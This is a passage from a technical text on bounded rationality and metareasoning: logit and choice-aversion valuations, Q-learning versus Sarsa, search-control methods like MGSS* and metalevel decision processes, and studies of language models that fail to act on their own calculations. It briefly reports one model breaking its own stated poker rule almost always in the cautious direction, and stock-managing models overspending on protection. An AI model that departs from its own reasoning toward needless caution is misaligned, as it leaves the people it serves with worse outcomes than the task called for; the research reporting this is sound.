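Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, attribute randomness to limited deliberation. The agent begins with prior choice probabilities Q, its tendencies before it has thought about the problem. Thinking moves them to new probabilities P, at a cost that grows with the distance between the two. The agent maximises

the sum over *c* of P(*c*) × V(*c*), minus (1/λ) × the sum over *c* of P(*c*) × log(P(*c*) / Q(*c*)).

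With equal priors, the best P is the logit rule again. The value of the choice is also a log-sum-exp, but each term has its prior as a weight:

V(*n*) = (1/λ) × log of the sum over *c* of Q(*c*) × e^(λV(*c*)).

For options worth 10 and 8 with priors of ½ each, these weights lower the value from 10.13 to 9.43. The agent's choices yield 9.76 on average, and subtracting 0.33 for deliberation gives 9.43. An analyst who has already deducted the agent's thinking time elsewhere in the tree should therefore use 9.76 to avoid deducting it twice.

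Ortega and colleagues justify the cost with a simple model of search. The agent draws options at random from Q until it accepts one. The further an option's value is below the best possible value, the less likely the agent is to accept it. With options worth 10 and 8, the agent draws an average of 1.76 options. The logarithm of 1.76 is 0.57, which is the difference between 10 and 9.43.

Adding another option worth 8 lowers the value to 9.14 if all three options have equal priors, but the value stays at 9.43 if the two 8s share the prior weight that one had before. An agent that groups two similar restaurants together as "somewhere else" therefore loses no value when the second of the pair opens.

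The same formula covers every kind of node. As λ grows, the value approaches the maximum. As λ approaches 0, it becomes the average under Q, which is the rule for a chance node. A large negative λ gives the minimum, the rule for an opponent's node. Ortega and colleagues can therefore fold back a tree in which each node has its own λ, with expecti-max and minimax as limiting cases.

### Choice aversion

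In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) looked for a model of an agent between one that welcomes every new option and one that prefers fewer. They subtract κ × log(*m*) from the ordinary log-sum-exp, where *m* is the number of options and κ measures the agent's dislike of large menus. At κ = 0, the model is dynamic logit. At κ = 1 and a precision of 1, it gives the same values as Ortega and Braun's formula with equal priors.

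| How the analyst values the choice | Options 10 and 8 | Options 10, 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (expecti-max) | 10 | 10 |
| Average over logit mistakes | 9.76 | 9.57 |
| Log-sum-exp, κ = 0 | 10.13 | 10.24 |
| Choice aversion, κ = 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.69 |
| Choice aversion, κ = 1 | 9.43 | 9.14 |

The agent wants the extra 8 only if κ is below about 0.28. At κ = 1, it wants a new option only if it would choose that option more often than random picking would. No single κ reproduces the average in both cases, because κ would have to be 0.53 for the two options and 0.61 for the three.

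Fudenberg and Strzalecki use a magazine subscription to show how a modeller could estimate κ. A reader who buys single issues can skip the dull ones but has to decide every time. If prices are the same either way, a reader who would skip three issues in ten will tend to subscribe when κ is above about 0.51.

The model also links the size of menus to the timing of choices. Suppose an agent will receive something on a fixed date and can choose it now or later. At κ = 0 it prefers to choose now, even though waiting carries no penalty, because it is impatient and gets the benefit of the shocks when it chooses. At κ = 1 or more, choosing is a burden and the agent puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common these combinations of preferences are.

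Each way of valuing a choice has some awkward consequence. Ke proved that three plausible properties cannot all hold:

- improving an option, without making the other worse, always makes a menu of two better;
- the menu is worth no more than its better option and no less than its worse one;
- an option that becomes hopelessly bad stops affecting the menu's value.

To see why, suppose two options are both worth 5. By the second property, the menu is worth 5. If one option then gets steadily worse, the first property requires the menu's value to drop below 5 and keep falling, but the third requires it to return to 5.

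| How the analyst values the choice | Improvements always help | Value lies between the options | Hopeless options do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, fixed error rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average, logit mistakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp, κ = 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice aversion, κ = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

In Ke's example of the failure under logit mistakes, a menu with options worth 2.1 and 1 is worth about 1.83, but a menu with an option worth 2 and a terrible one is worth almost 2. This is because the person hardly ever takes the terrible one by mistake. The log-sum-exp fails differently. It gives two certain wins, each worth 1, a combined value of 1.69 at a precision of 1, although a player can win only once. It is therefore unsuitable for chances of winning, unless the player enjoys one win more than another.

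When κ = 1, a terrible option lowers the menu's value to the agent by an amount set by the menu's size, however easy the option is to avoid. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer one great option to the same option with several awful ones added, because comparing options takes effort and people make mistakes. Whether this preference is right for a given agent depends on whether it must inspect the awful options before dismissing them.

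### Better information and more mistakes

An agent may learn something useful before a later choice and still choose badly. In the earlier game example, the alternative to a safe 0.6 chance of winning is a later choice between two 0.5 positions. If the player will see both outcomes first, a mistake matters only when exactly one position is a win, which happens half the time. If it then picks the losing position with probability *e*, its chance of winning is

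¼ + ½ × (1 − *e*) = 0.75 − 0.5*e*.

The later choice is better than the safe move if *e* is below 0.3. Under a logit choice rule, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, this requires a precision above about 0.85. At *e* = 0.5 the player chooses at random, so the information is worth nothing.

If the player sees both outcomes only with probability *r*, and otherwise learns nothing, the later choice is worth 0.5 + *r* × (0.25 − 0.5*e*). Information and accuracy multiply, so a player that sees the outcomes less often must also make fewer mistakes for the later choice to beat the safe move. At *r* = 0.8, *e* must be below 0.25, and at *r* = 0.5, it must be below 0.1.

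When time is short, a longer search can raise *e* as well as *r*. Suppose it would raise *r* from 0.5 to 1 but leave the player rushed, so that *e* rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The value of the later choice then rises from about 0.61 to 0.65, so the longer search is worthwhile. If the rush raised *e* to 0.3 instead, the later choice would be worth 0.6, and the player would do better with the shorter search.

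## Estimating follow-through from past behaviour

An agent can estimate a fixed error rate or a logit precision most directly from a record of its own past choices. Suppose a chess player reviews 40 critical positions from old games. The player studied the right line in 32 of them, calculated it correctly in 24 of those 32, and played the winning move in 21 of those 24. The probability of follow-through is then 21 in 40, or about 0.53. In the small tree with a safe act worth 6 and a later choice between 10 and 0, this player should take the safe act. The separate counts also show that calculation is worth practising, because calculating every studied line correctly would raise the probability to 0.7, which is enough to justify the risk.

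An agent that is a program can also simulate the later choice. It copies the later position, runs its own decision procedure there many times and counts how often it takes each option. This needs no record of past behaviour, but each run uses about as much computation as the real choice will. If the agent knows which position it will reach, it may do better to think now and store the answer. Simulation is more useful when chance will pick one of many positions, or when the procedure is partly random, as in a language model that samples its words.

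Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, read choice probabilities directly from the model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of four moves, and recorded the probability of each. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. Each reading shows what the model would do if it stopped thinking at that point, so an early reading is a poor forecast of what it will choose after thinking further.

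### Q-learning and Sarsa

An agent can also skip the forecast and learn the value of each act from what happened after it. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Q(*S*, *A*) is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *A* in state *S*. After each action, the program observes a reward *R* and a new state *S*′, and adjusts its estimate slightly to reflect both.

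Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the rule

Q(*S*, *A*) ← Q(*S*, *A*) + α × [*R* + γ × (max over *a* of Q(*S*′, *a*)) − Q(*S*, *A*)].

Sarsa uses the rule

Q(*S*, *A*) ← Q(*S*, *A*) + α × [*R* + γ × Q(*S*′, *A*′) − Q(*S*, *A*)].

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. *A*′ is the action the agent actually takes in *S*′, and Sarsa is named after the sequence *S*, *A*, *R*, *S*′, *A*′. The rules differ only in the value they use for the new state. Like expecti-max, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, so over many visits each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

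A later variant, expected Sarsa, replaces Q(*S*′, *A*′) with the average over all the next actions, weighted by the agent's choice probabilities π:

Q(*S*, *A*) ← Q(*S*, *A*) + α × [*R* + γ × (sum over *a* of π(*a* | *S*′) × Q(*S*′, *a*)) − Q(*S*, *A*)].

The table applies the three rules to the risky act in the small tree. The agent chooses the option worth 10 half the time. Its current estimate for the risky act is 6, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no immediate reward or discounting.

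| Rule | New estimate if the agent next takes the 10 | New estimate if it next takes the 0 | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 6.4 | 5.4 | Fluctuates around 5 |
| Expected Sarsa | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5 |

If the safe act is worth 6, an agent that uses Q-learning will keep taking the risk and average 5. The other two rules lead it to choose the safe act.

Expected Sarsa requires the agent's choice probabilities. These are available for a program that sets its own rate of random choices, but a person who sometimes loses concentration usually doesn't know theirs. Sarsa uses the choices the agent actually makes instead of their probabilities, so it can allow for mistakes even if the agent has never estimated how often they happen.

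### Walking beside a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff-walking task shows the difference between the rules. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. A move into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. Every other move earns −1, and rewards are not discounted. The agent takes the move with the highest estimate nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random to keep exploring. Each of the other three moves therefore has a probability of 0.025.

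The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. Q-learning leads the agent to this route, while Sarsa leads it across the top of the grid, which takes 17 moves. Under both rules the agent learns that stepping off the edge is disastrous. Q-learning updates each estimate using only the best next move, so the low value of stepping off doesn't lower the estimates for earlier moves. Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes next, so the estimate for the previous move drops each time the agent steps off.

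An agent on the edge route can step off at random from any of ten squares, so it falls on about 22 per cent of crossings if it spends one move on each square. The penalties average about 10 × 0.025 × 100 = 25 per crossing, while the detour adds only 4 moves. In Sutton and Barto's runs, the total reward per attempt settled near −25 with Sarsa and near −50 with Q-learning. The agent explores on purpose, but its random moves lower the value of the edge route just as accidental slips at the same rate would.

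If the agents stopped exploring abruptly after training, the ranking would reverse, and the Q-learning agent would take 13 moves and the Sarsa agent 17. If they instead explore less and less until they stop, but still try every move in every square often enough, both rules lead to the shortest route. By the same rough arithmetic, the edge route does better than the one across the top when the agent chooses at random less than about 1.6 per cent of the time. Q-learning's values are therefore right for an agent that will soon stop making random moves, and Sarsa's for one that will keep making them at the present rate.

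Sarsa's estimates are noisy because each update depends on a single choice. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues report in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that averaging over the choice probabilities reduces this noise, which permits a higher learning rate. In their cliff-walking experiments, expected Sarsa earned more over the first 100 attempts than Sarsa or Q-learning at every learning rate tested. Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning as exploration goes to zero, because its weighted average approaches the maximum.

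Q-learning can overvalue a later choice even when the agent makes no slips, because of the optimizer's curse. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, going right ends the task with a reward of 0, while going left leads to many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Some of those actions give high rewards at first by luck, so a Q-learning agent goes left far too often early in training. Double Q-learning nearly removes the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action with the highest estimate and the other to value it.

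### Language models that ignore their own calculations

Language models write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can check whether a model takes the option its reasoning favours. They call the failure to take that option the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, which made 50 choices in each of 64 bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average.

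The researchers told the model to use the upper-confidence-bound rule, which scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for buttons tried less often and infinite for untried ones. The model had to calculate the scores and then press the button with the highest score. A calculation counted as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the scores were slightly off.

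Schmied and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the calculations were correct, although the detailed figures in the 2026 version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* add up to about 90 per cent. The model calculated correctly and pressed the best button in 21.6 per cent of all decisions. In another 58.1 per cent, it calculated correctly but pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, and in 10.6 per cent it calculated correctly but pressed something else. The model therefore acted on only about 24 per cent of its correct calculations.

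These failures were systematic. The model usually stayed with a familiar button when the rule called for an untried one, and more forceful instructions made little difference. When the researchers had it try every button first, its results came close to those of a program that follows the rule exactly. A single error rate for all its choices would therefore be too high where the rule favours a familiar button and too low where it favours an untried one. The figures also do not measure how much reward the model lost, since a familiar button may give nearly as much reward as the best one.

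Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs. After training, the 2-billion version tried more of the buttons and was less likely to repeat the most common action in its history. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion version, which they did not train.

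*PaperGuide* (2026), which is mainly about training small models to read research papers, includes a more direct comparison on bandits with three options. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B identified the best option in only 13.7 per cent of its decisions and chose it in 41.6 per cent of those. After training, these figures rose to 16.5 and 50.3 per cent.

### Results for newer models

Newer models usually carry out a decision once they have stated it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), three models played simulated poker and stated each decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

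More often, Haiku's stated decision did not follow from its calculation. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent. The rule it had just restated was to raise above about 22 per cent, but it chose only to call, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. When Haiku broke its stated rule despite estimating the inputs well, it chose the more cautious action 99.5 per cent of the time.

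Reasoning before acting seems to help models choose the action their own beliefs favour. In a test in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to choose the action that its own stated probabilities implied. It did so reliably with a medium amount of thinking, and 87.0 to 89.9 per cent of the time without any. Okcu and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices, then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. These losses are rough estimates, since the estimated values predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new situations.

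The benefit of reasoning varies with the task. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which outside tools a task required and separately observed which ones they used. On tasks that required tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 out of 100 for its judgements but only 57.3 for its actions. The version that reasons first scored 97.7 for judgements and 97.2 for actions. On tasks that required no tools, however, GPT-5.5 correctly said that none were needed 68.1 per cent of the time but refrained from using any only 32.7 per cent of the time. A needless search may do little harm, so this gap may matter less than a failure to use a required tool.

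Follow-through is harder to define when an agent has to decide how strongly to respond. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models correctly named 84 to 88 per cent of hidden problems, such as port congestion, usually within a week. In runs where the problems persisted, the importer still ended 34 to 43 per cent of correctly diagnosed weeks out of stock.

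Some of those shortages were probably unavoidable, since the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. The two models that ran out least often in such weeks had the worst results overall, because they spent more on protection than it was worth. Both did worse than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign. An analyst valuing such a choice needs the probabilities and costs of several responses, because a yes-or-no measure of follow-through would miss the overspending.

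For some tasks, a designer can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, carry out the last step. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* notes that such a program can run an algorithm that the model has written but cannot execute reliably. If the program's output directly determines the action, the model cannot then depart from it.

### Few records and changed circumstances

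An agent with a short record can only roughly estimate its probability of follow-through. Suppose it has followed through seven times in ten. If every probability was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.67. The risky act in the small tree is then worth 6.7, so the agent should take it, but there is still about a 30 per cent chance that the true probability is below the required 0.6. The agent could add records of less similar choices, but the button experiments show that an agent may behave very differently at a different kind of choice point.

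A cautious agent may also stop collecting records. If it has tried the risky act once and failed to follow through, the same formula gives it a one-third probability of following through next time. It will then take the safe act every time and never find out if its true rate is much higher, such as 0.9. An occasional risky attempt would provide new evidence, but if the estimate was right, each attempt has a lower expected value than the safe act.

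Errors in the record can be just as misleading. Wang also inferred Haiku's decisions from its free-form reasoning, and found that they differed from its actions 26.4 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent. The inferred decision was often a move that the model had considered and rejected. An analyst using the wrong figure would estimate follow-through at about 0.74. If the worse option in the small tree were worth −20, the risky act would require a follow-through probability of about 0.87, so the analyst would wrongly advise against it.

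Small changes in circumstances can alter how often an agent follows through. When Wang told Haiku to apply its rule mechanically, the share of decisions in which it misapplied the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to move a file after a change in which files were locked. Without reasoning, it moved the file that was now locked in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4. After reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. An estimate based on its choices without reasoning would be much too low for its choices after reasoning. The forecast may also change what the agent does.

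A record also reflects the policy the agent was following at the time. A chess player who enters complicated positions only when well rested may have an excellent record in them, but that record will not predict how the player does when tired. If the agent's choice probabilities have changed and the analyst knows both the old and the new ones, the analyst can weight each old result by the new probability of the choice behind it divided by the old probability. Suppose an agent used to choose equally often between an option worth 10 and one worth 0, and will now choose the 10 nine times in ten. Each past 10 gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each past 0 a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the average becomes ½ × 1.8 × 10 + ½ × 0.2 × 0 = 9, the expected value under the new policy.

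The weights multiply over several choices. A run of five good choices would have a weight of about 19, so a few runs can dominate the average. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, where a run can return to the same choice many times, estimates of this kind had not settled after millions of runs. If the agent never took an option under its old policy, there are no results to reweight, and the analyst has to get that option's value from another source.

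## Choosing which computations to run

A program with a few minutes to compute needs a quick way to decide what to compute next and when to stop. Its decision depends on forecasts of what it will compute afterwards and which external action it will take when it stops. Researchers have simplified the first forecast in several ways. For the second, nearly all assume that the program will take whichever action then has the highest estimated value.

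### MGSS* and the single-step assumption

In MGSS*, the Othello program that Russell and Wefald built in 1989, each computation expands one leaf of the game tree by generating and evaluating the positions one move beyond it. The program repeatedly performs the expansion with the highest estimated net value and stops when no expansion has a positive estimated net value.

These estimates also take time, but the program can skip many of them. Suppose its best move is worth 5 and another is worth 3, because the opponent has a reply that leads to a position worth 3. Raising the value of any other reply cannot raise the second move above 3, since the opponent can still choose the reply worth 3. Russell and Wefald proved theorems that identify such irrelevant leaves. MGSS* used the same leaf evaluations as its alpha-beta opponent and won while expanding significantly fewer positions.

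Russell later built MGSS2, which generates one new position at a time and can abandon a leaf as soon as it becomes irrelevant. Against alpha-beta search two moves deep, each program won 8 games, and MGSS2 examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against alpha-beta search six moves deep, MGSS2 won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Russell had set MGSS2's penalty for using time so that it would play at least as well as its opponent, so the saving in positions is more informative than the score. However, a count of positions leaves out the time spent choosing them. Frank points out that the original MGSS* played better for a given number of positions, but not necessarily in a given time.

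MGSS2 also allows for moves it has not yet examined. If it has found a move worth 5 at one of its own later nodes, and one unexamined move is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9, it values the node at ½ × 5 + ½ × 9 = 7. This assumes the player will examine the unexamined move before choosing.

Because of the single-step assumption, both versions stop once no single expansion can change the move. Suppose again that the best move is worth 5 and a rival move is worth 3, but that the opponent now has two replies to the rival move, each leading to a position worth 3. Even if expanding one of these positions raised its value to 8, the opponent would choose the other, and the rival move would still be worth 3. Every expansion therefore has a negative net value, however little time it takes, and the program moves without checking whether both positions are better than estimated. According to Frank,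 MGSS* reaches this point very quickly in practice.

### Baum and Smith's expected step size

Baum and Smith wanted a measure that credits a leaf for the search that might follow it. According to Frank, their early draft begins with the expected benefit of all future expansion, which is the gain from learning the true value of every leaf and then choosing the best move. The expected step size of a leaf is the average amount, up or down, by which this benefit would change if the program learned the value of that leaf alone. A change in either direction is useful because a rise gives the program reason to keep searching and a fall lets it avoid wasting time.

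In the earlier chess position, the current move is worth 5, a rival is worth 9 only if two defences both fail, and learning about both defences is worth 1. If the program checks one defence and it fails, the remaining benefit rises to ½ × 4 = 2. If the defence works, the benefit falls to 0. The benefit changes by 1 in either case, so the expected step size is 1, even though the check has no benefit under the single-step assumption.

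To decide when to stop, Baum and Smith compare the benefit of all future expansion with the penalty for the next round of search. If each check carries a penalty of 0.5, the program makes the first check, because the benefit of 1 is more than 0.5, and makes the second only if the first defence fails. A perfect metalevel would do the same. But if the penalty is 0.8 per check, the value of the first check is ½ × (2 − 0.8) − 0.8 = −0.2, even if the program chooses perfectly afterwards. The program should play its current move, yet it makes the check because 1 is still more than 0.8. The stopping rule works well only if most of the benefit comes from the next round. Here the benefit requires two rounds, but the rule counts the penalty for only the first.

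To make the measure quick to use, Baum and Smith also assumed that expanding a leaf reveals its exact value and that the importance of a set of leaves is the sum of their separate importances. They showed by counterexample that the second assumption does not always hold. In the chess position, the step sizes of the two checks add up to 2, but together the checks are worth only 1. Baum and Smith accepted such errors because these affect how efficiently the program searches, whereas errors in evaluating the finished tree directly affect its choice of move.

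Recalculating every leaf's importance after each expansion would also be too slow, so in each round the program expands a fixed fraction of the leaves, choosing the most important. Baum and Smith calculated that, in chess, growing a tree this way takes about 2.2 times as long as evaluating the finished tree once. If one long forced line decides the game, however, the program spends much of its time on other lines while following that one.

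Frank thought expected step size needed experimental support more than any other part of the method. Baum and Smith later reported Othello victories for the whole method, but these do not show how much this measure contributed. Frank also objected to treating time only as a resource the program uses up. If the opponent is short of time, a complicated position may be a good choice because the opponent is more likely to blunder there.

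### Metalevel decision processes

Hay and colleagues call their tree of possible computations a metalevel decision process. Each state is a list *s* of the results so far. Each computation gives a reward of −*c*, and stopping gives a reward equal to the largest μ_*i*(*s*), where μ_*i*(*s*) is the expected utility of external action *i* given those results.

A metalevel policy π specifies which choice to make in each state. If *N* is the number of computations the agent runs before stopping, and S_*N* is its list of results at that point, the value of the policy is

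V^π(*s*) = the expected value of (max over *i* of μ_*i*(S_*N*)) − *cN*.

This formula works for any policy, including one that uses the results of its computations poorly. The optimal policy has the highest value from every state, so using it to value a computation again assumes a perfect metalevel. Unlike MGSS*, an agent that values computations this way credits each one with everything worth doing afterwards, but it assumes that it will do those things.

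Under any policy, the reward for stopping also assumes that the agent will choose the external action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in the chess position, with a penalty of 0.5 per check, after finding that both defences fail, the agent plays the rival move with probability *p* and its original move otherwise. The second check is worth 2*p* − 0.5 if the first defence has failed. As long as this is positive, the first check is worth ½ × (2*p* − 0.5) − 0.5 = *p* − 0.75. An agent that would play the rival move with probability below 0.75 should not begin checking, even if its metalevel is otherwise perfect.

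### How long an optimal agent computes

The value formula implies that an optimal agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. Because the agent could stop at once, the average improvement in its final choice must be at least *c* times the average number of computations. That improvement cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning every utility exactly, so dividing this gain by *c* gives the limit.

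A particular run may last much longer than average. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action repeatedly. If a success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each simulation subtracts 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the numbers are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations. (The paper mistakenly gives 1/3.) No fixed number of simulations is therefore certain to be enough, although the chance of needing more than ten is under 2 per cent.

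Many game programs choose their simulations with UCT, which applies an upper-confidence-bound rule throughout the search tree. Such rules come from bandit problems, which Hay and colleagues argue are the wrong model for choosing simulations. Trying a poor option in a bandit problem loses real reward, but simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a program has less reason to avoid it. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of trials.

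### Myopic and blinkered policies

Hay and colleagues call a policy based on the single-step assumption myopic. They proved that an optimal policy computes whenever the myopic policy does. They also proved a partial converse, that an optimal policy stops now if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state the agent could still reach by computing. This second result does not justify stopping in the chess position, because the myopic policy stops at the start but would make the second check if it learned that one defence fails.

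The theorem does help when each further result matters less than the last. Suppose an agent must choose between an action that succeeds with known probability λ and one whose probability of success could equally be anything from 0 to 1. The more the agent simulates the second action, the less each new result changes its estimate. Eventually the expected benefit of any single simulation falls below *c*, the utility lost by running it, and stays below it. Hay and colleagues used this to prove that an optimal agent runs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations. With λ = ½ and *c* = 0.01, the limit is 22, so a computer can easily fold back the whole metalevel tree.

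For larger problems, they propose a blinkered policy, which values a computation as if all later ones will concern the same external action. It applies when each computation gives information about only one action, so it can solve a separate small problem for each action. In the chess position, both checks concern the rival move, so the policy finds the right plan. The value it assigns to a computation is at least the single-step value and at most the perfect-metalevel value.

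The blinkered policy can fail to account for the benefit of examining several actions in turn. In another example from Hay and colleagues, action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and action 3 has a known value. The agent can learn the value of action 1 or action 2, losing 0.2 in utility for each value it learns.

| Known value of action 3 | Value of checking action 1 first | Value of checking action 2 first |
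|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.0125 |
| 1 | +0.1375 | +0.2 |

These values assume a perfect metalevel. When action 3 is worth 0, checking action 2 first is worthwhile only because the agent can then check action 1 if action 2 turns out to be poor. The blinkered policy leaves out that second check, so it values the first at −0.2. The best first check also depends on action 3, although neither check reveals anything about it. An agent therefore cannot always find the best computation by scoring each action separately.

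Hay and colleagues tested several policies on problems with 25 actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. The blinkered policy did significantly better than the others over a wide range of penalties per simulation. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a state in which no single simulation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose simulations at the first move in the search tree by an upper bound on the value of their information. UCT still chose the moves deeper in the tree. On a 9 × 9 board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the ordinary UCT version. When it stopped early, it saved the unused simulations for later moves. Running a simulation now therefore gives up what it would be worth later in the game, which depends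 on how well the program will use it then. They instead set this value to a constant chosen by experiment. The modified program's advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early on a small budget led to poor moves and saving simulations from a large one brought little benefit.

### Learning when to compute

*Learning to select computations* avoids solving the whole decision process by learning a formula for the value of a computation. The expected improvement from a computation followed by the best continuation lies between two figures that are easier to estimate: the improvement if the agent acts immediately afterwards, and the improvement if it learns everything. The formula is

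*w*₁ × (single-step benefit) + *w*₂ × (benefit of learning everything) + *w*₃ × (benefit of learning everything relevant to this computation) − *w*₄ × (cost).

The first three weights add up to 1. The cost has a weight of at least 1, which lets the formula account for the cost of later computations. In the chess position, the single-step benefit is 0 and the other two benefits are 1. With *w*₄ = 1 and a cost of 0.5 per check, the agent makes the first check if *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to more than 0.5.

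Callaway, Gul and their colleagues trained the policy by trying different weights on thousands of simulated problems and keeping those that gave the highest average reward after subtracting penalties for computing. Each trial ran the policy until it stopped, so the reward reflected what the policy did after each computation, including any mistakes. An agent trained this way does not need to assume that it will choose later computations optimally.

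It still assumes that the agent always acts on its results in the final step. When the policy stops, its reward is the expected utility of the external act that is best given its current beliefs. If those beliefs come from an unbiased model and the agent acts on them, this reward equals the average real reward and varies less between trials. But if the agent often ignores the results of its computations, training will overvalue those computations.

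In a test of when to stop computing, the agent could run up to 29 computations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned policy's reward was at most 5.19 per cent below the optimum at every computation cost tested. At costs where more than one computation was worthwhile, the learned policy did 20.3 per cent better than the myopic policy on average.

In the next tests, the agent either chose among two to five options or planned a route through a tree whose rewards it could uncover at a cost. The table gives the average reward after costs, which is measured per step for the planning test.

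| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not reported |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal policy scored 0.660 in the choice test. The deep Q-network, a neural network trained by a form of Q-learning, did worse than the learned formula despite far more training. For planning, the researchers had to extend the blinkered policy because one reward can affect several routes. They could calculate the optimum only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learned policy achieved 98.4 per cent of it.

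### Deciding whether to evacuate

The final test was a more detailed version of the tornado problem. An emergency manager has 24 hours to run storm simulations and then decides which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Evacuating a city costs 1, and leaving people in a city that is badly hit costs 20. Before any simulation, each city has a 10 per cent chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager should evacuate.

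If one simulation predicts no serious damage, the estimated chance falls to 5 per cent. Staying then has an expected cost of 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation of a city has no benefit under the single-step assumption. A second favourable result lowers the chance to 3.3 per cent and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. The probability that both results are favourable is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Running two simulations and cancelling the evacuation if both are favourable therefore saves about 0.855 × 0.33 = 0.285 on average. If the manager would cancel only half the time after two favourable results, the average saving falls to about 0.14.

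*Learning to select computations* compared the learned policy with spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. The policy took only a few milliseconds to choose a simulation, while running one took from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Even with a generous allowance deducted for the time spent choosing, the policy led to better decisions at every simulation length tested, with a larger advantage for 30 cities than for 10. The comparison left out the time spent training the policy, which is reasonable if managers will reuse the policy many times. The agent also had an exact model of how its computations change its beliefs, which a real agent may not have.

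Researchers have used similar training to control how long language models reason. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), Arora and Zanette reward a model for correct answers, but less when its reasoning is longer. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck reward correct answers and penalise the model for departing from a length stated in the prompt. Both rewards depend on the answer the model gives, so neither method requires assuming perfect follow-through. A model that works out the right answer but writes a different one gets no reward for correctness. The L1 model does not have to judge whether further reasoning is worthwhile, however, because the prompt sets the length.

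### Static and dynamic values

An agent can often postpone a computation until after its next external action. Sezener's 2018 work on planning, later developed with Peter Dayan, defines two values for a computation in this case. The static value assumes that the agent will do no more computing before its later choices, while the dynamic value assumes that it can compute without limit before them.

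The difference matters in the game with a safe move worth 0.6 and a second move that leads to a choice between two positions, each independently a win with probability 0.5. Suppose the player can check one position before moving. If it is a win, the player makes the second move and wins. If it is a loss, the second move is worth only 0.5, so the player makes the safe move. The player's average chance of winning is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

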